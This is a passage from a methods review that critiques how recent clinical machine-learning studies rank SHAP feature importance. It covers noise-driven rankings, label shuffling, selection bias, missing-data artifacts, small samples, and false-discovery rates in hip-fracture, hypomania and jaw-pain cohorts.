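Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, studied an even smaller cohort of 88 patients in rehabilitation after hip-fracture surgery. They retrained their models in each of 50 cross-validation folds, computed SHAP only for held-out patients, and counted how often each of 21 features ranked in the top five. For recovery of daily activities, hemoglobin and age ranked in the top five in at least 86% of folds with both random forests and XGBoost, and a marker of kidney function did so in 98% of folds with random forests.

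These rates are close to what pure noise can produce. Eleven of the 21 features are continuous, and tree models are strongly biased toward continuous features. Suppose a linear model has 11 independent features, none related to the outcome, and is refitted on random 80% subsets of the patients. The feature that fits best in the full dataset then ranks in the top five in about 98% of subsets, and the second-best in about 90%. Computing SHAP values on held-out patients doesn't prevent this, because the ranking still depends mainly on the fitted model.

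The results for pain relief suggest that this is a practical problem. The AUC was 0.515 to 0.566, with a standard error of about 0.065 for 57 improved and 31 unimproved patients, so the models may have done no better than chance. Bone density was still one of the most consistent predictors, and lower density predicted more pain relief. But the average density scores of the two groups, −3.12 and −2.79, differ by only 1.4 standard errors (p ≈ 0.18). A comparison of averages could miss a non-linear effect, but these results show little signal to explain.

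Chen and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for later studies and call the association with bone density unexpected. For daily activities, they found that platelet count ranked in the top five in 32% of folds with random forests and 90% with XGBoost.

### Shuffled labels in the hypomania study

In *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder*, Halabi, Alda and colleagues (2026) compared their models with noise. They analyzed data from 43 people who wore a ring that records sleep and activity and whose self-ratings showed at least one period of hypomania, a milder form of mania. They computed 252 features from the ring recordings and daily self-ratings, and kept all of a person's data in the same cross-validation fold.

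Shuffling the labels 100 times gave a p-value below 0.01 for the AUC of every leading model, which is about the smallest value 100 shuffles can give. Like Andrade's accuracy tests, this test addresses only the complete null. For single features, the team computed SHAP on held-out data, measured permutation importance over 100 bootstrap samples, and compared the top five features of each data type between hypomanic and healthy periods. They made this comparison on the same participants they used for the ranking, and corrected for multiple testing only across the five selected features.

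Choosing features this way can make noise statistically significant. The five strongest of 252 independent useless features typically have p-values between 0.003 and 0.02, and all five would pass a correction for five tests. Halabi and colleagues chose from fewer candidates within each data type, and most of the differences they found were between 1 and 2.2 standard deviations. Selection alone is unlikely to explain differences that large.

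The feature computation is a more plausible source of error. The strongest features were spectral entropies, which measure how irregular a signal is. Without normalization, the maximum possible entropy rises with the length of the recording. Hypomanic periods lasted 10.7 days on average. If the healthy segments were longer, every signal would look more regular during hypomania, even if it was unrelated to mood. The paper describes both seven-day windows and segments of more than seven days, so it is unclear whether this happened. Label shuffling and the other checks above would not detect such an artifact, because it is a real pattern in the data.

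Agreement between models can also mislead. Shabaan, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning approach to predict treatment response in myofascial pain patients*, trained a random forest and XGBoost on 438 patients with jaw-muscle pain. The two SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.93, which they took as a sign that the signal was real. But both models learned from the same patients and would pick up the same chance associations. The rankings for a second cohort of 639 patients also matched closely, with correlations above 0.99, but they came from the same models, so close agreement was likely whether or not the features were useful. The models' AUC of 0.77 to 0.79 in the new cohort is better evidence, though it supports the models as a whole rather than each feature.

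### How many medical papers test anything

Before writing the CLE-SH package, Kim and colleagues searched PubMed for papers from the first week of April 2024 that mentioned both SHAP and machine learning. They found 38 and could read 33, of which 85% contained a SHAP summary plot. Among the papers that showed only some of their features, 15% had used a feature-selection method, and most of the others showed a round number of features, such as 10 or 20. One paper applied a statistical method to its SHAP values, but to group patients rather than to test the SHAP results.

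None of the 33 papers tested whether its SHAP values differed from chance. If 9% of all such papers had done so, a sample of 33 would contain none only about 4% of the time, so the true rate was probably below 9%. The sample covers a single week and is not entirely medical, since the reference list includes papers on river flow and porous plastics.

Untested rankings can be unstable even in a well-known dataset. According to *The Attribution Impossibility*, published studies treat the order of the breast-cancer perimeter and area measurements as stable, but the two swapped ranks about half the time. Published studies also treat the order of three other pairs as stable, and those pairs swapped in 28% to 42% of comparisons. The three cohort studies from 2026 did resample their patients, but only the hypomania study compared anything with shuffled data.

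### Error rates at clinical sample sizes

No published study appears to have measured how often BorutaShap, powershap, shapicant or a bootstrap of SHAP scores reaches the right conclusion with 50 to 200 patients. The closest is *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026), which used simulated datasets of 20, 40 and 60 records.

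They address the error that comes from choosing features and testing them on the same data. Their method corrects for this as follows.

1. Score each feature by how much it reduces the regression's penalized error when added to each subset of the others, and average the reductions with Shapley's weights.
2. Keep the $k$ features with the highest scores.
3. Recompute the score of each kept feature, using only subsets of the other kept features.
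4. Compare this score only with those it could have had in datasets that lead to the same selection and the same penalty. The p-value comes from this restricted null distribution.

In the simulations, a test without the correction rejected true null hypotheses too often, while the corrected test had a type I error rate near 5%. So a valid test is possible with as few as 20 records. The correction reduces power, because the test can use only the information left over after selection.

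The null hypothesis is that adding the feature to a subset of the others never reduces the error, even when the subset is empty. This is false for a redundant copy of a real predictor, so rejecting it does not show that a feature adds anything to the others. Shida and colleagues assume a continuous outcome with normal noise of known variance, which rules out yes/no outcomes such as the need for oxygen. Their scores measure error in the training data and are not SHAP values, so the result does not show that tests based on SHAP are valid.

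Other simulations either use more records or repeat each setting too few times:

- *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) simulates 500 records with five features. Its confidence intervals contain the true value too rarely when two features have a correlation of 0.9, because the formula understates the standard error.
- *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025), the source of the kernel-based test described earlier, simulates no fewer than 250 people.
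- *Fast Calculation of Feature Contributions in Boosting Trees* (2024) compares three ways of dividing $R^2$ among features in 1000 simulated datasets per setting. Estimates of SPVIM for useless features were biased away from zero, and in general the bias grew quickly as the sample shrank. SAGE had almost no such bias.
- *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) goes down to 100 records with 10 or 30 features, but with only five simulated datasets per setting, which is too few to estimate error rates well.

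The simulations by Chamma and colleagues and in *MinShap* use as few as 100 records, but neither tests SHAP scores. Calculations with a linear model, like those in the running example, are the best available guide to SHAP scores at these sizes.

### Missing data and tuning

Missing values can make a useless feature predictive. Suppose 30% of the patients without a complication lack a certain blood test, while every patient with the complication has it. If the analyst fills the gaps with the median, 30% of the patients without the complication share the same value, and a tree can isolate that value with two splits. The test then gets a high SHAP score even if its results are unrelated to the complication, and the score is stable across bootstrap samples. Adding a yes/no column for "value missing" often reveals the problem, because the attribution tends to move to that column.

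Missing data depended on the outcome in the hypomania study. Participants missed 24.2% of their daily self-ratings in healthy periods and 7.8% in hypomanic ones. Halabi and colleagues filled the gaps with averages of similar days, which should smooth the signal and make healthy periods look more regular. They found the opposite, so the gap-filling does not explain their result. The AUC was also about the same (0.90 to 0.91) whether they filled the gaps in either of two ways or used only complete records.

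Chen and colleagues repeated the imputation in every fold, using medians computed from the training patients only. Imputation must also be repeated for each bootstrap sample or outcome shuffle.

Tuning on a small dataset is close to arbitrary. In the neoantigen study, the five settings of linear discriminant analysis differed by at most 0.014 in balanced accuracy, and tuning selected four different settings across the five cross-validation folds. González tuned in an inner loop of cross-validation, which keeps tuning from biasing the accuracy estimate. But the analyst must still choose a single final model to explain with SHAP, and that choice depends partly on chance.

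Chen and colleagues avoided most of this by using settings planned in advance. An outcome-shuffling test also takes less computation this way, since there is no tuning to repeat. The pneumonia team also tuned within folds, but first reduced its list of predictors using statistical associations and the lasso. If this step used all 206 children, the bootstrap does not repeat it and so understates the uncertainty about the predictors.

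### Uncommon outcomes

When few patients have the outcome, a dataset holds less information than its size suggests. In a logistic regression with a weak feature that has variance 1 and is independent of the others, the coefficient's standard error is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of patients and $p$ is the proportion with the outcome. The table applies this to the cohorts above. Its last column gives the odds ratio per standard deviation of the feature that an ordinary test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

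| Dataset | With outcome / total | Equally informative balanced sample | Standard error | Detectable odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neoantigens | 129 / 199 | 182 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Pneumonia, oxygen therapy | 42 / 206 | 134 | 0.17 | 1.6 |
| Fracture, daily activities | 46 / 88 | 88 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| Fracture, hip function | 23 / 88 | 68 | 0.24 | 2.0 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume one test on a single continuous feature. With a Bonferroni correction for the 21 features of the fracture study, the detectable odds ratio for hip function rises to about 2.6. If a feature correlates with others, its effect must be even larger to be detected.

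Many analysts give patients with the rarer outcome extra weight in training, as both the fracture and hypomania teams did. This makes the model predict the rarer outcome more often but does not add information. In a logistic regression, balanced weights do not change the standard error for a weak feature. In the hypomania study, weighting raised balanced accuracy by a median of 0.06 and the AUC by only 0.01.

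Creating artificial patients with the rarer outcome is riskier, because a test that counts them as real would overstate the sample size and give p-values that are too small.

### How many findings would be false

Suppose a study tests 30 candidate features, five of which are real, at the 5% level without correcting for multiple testing. If the power is 40%, then on average $5\times0.40=2$ real features and $25\times0.05=1.25$ useless ones will be significant, so about 38% of the significant findings are false.

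| Power | Real features found | Useless features found | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1.25 | 24% |
| 40% | 2 | 1.25 | 38% |
| 20% | 1 | 1.25 | 56% |

Cutting the sample from 100 patients to about 43 halves the power from 40% to 20%. This halves the number of true findings but leaves the number of false ones unchanged, so most findings become false. Power of 40% is realistic for clinical cohorts. A feature predicting hip function in the fracture study would have that power if its odds ratio were about 1.5 per standard deviation.

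The calculation assumes a valid test, but several of the methods above have a type I error rate higher than the nominal level. If the true rate is 15%, each of the same five real features is found about 60% of the time. The study then reports, on average, three real features and 3.75 useless ones, so 55% of its findings are false.

A Bonferroni correction removes most false findings but also most true ones. With 30 tests, power falls from 40% to about 8%. The study finds 0.4 real features and 0.04 useless ones on average, and about 65% of such studies find nothing.

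Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach statistical significance. With 40% power, the significant coefficient estimates for real features are on average about 1.6 times their true size, and with 20% power about 2.3 times. In a linear model, the published SHAP scores are too high by the same factors, so a follow-up study that bases its sample size on them will recruit too few patients.
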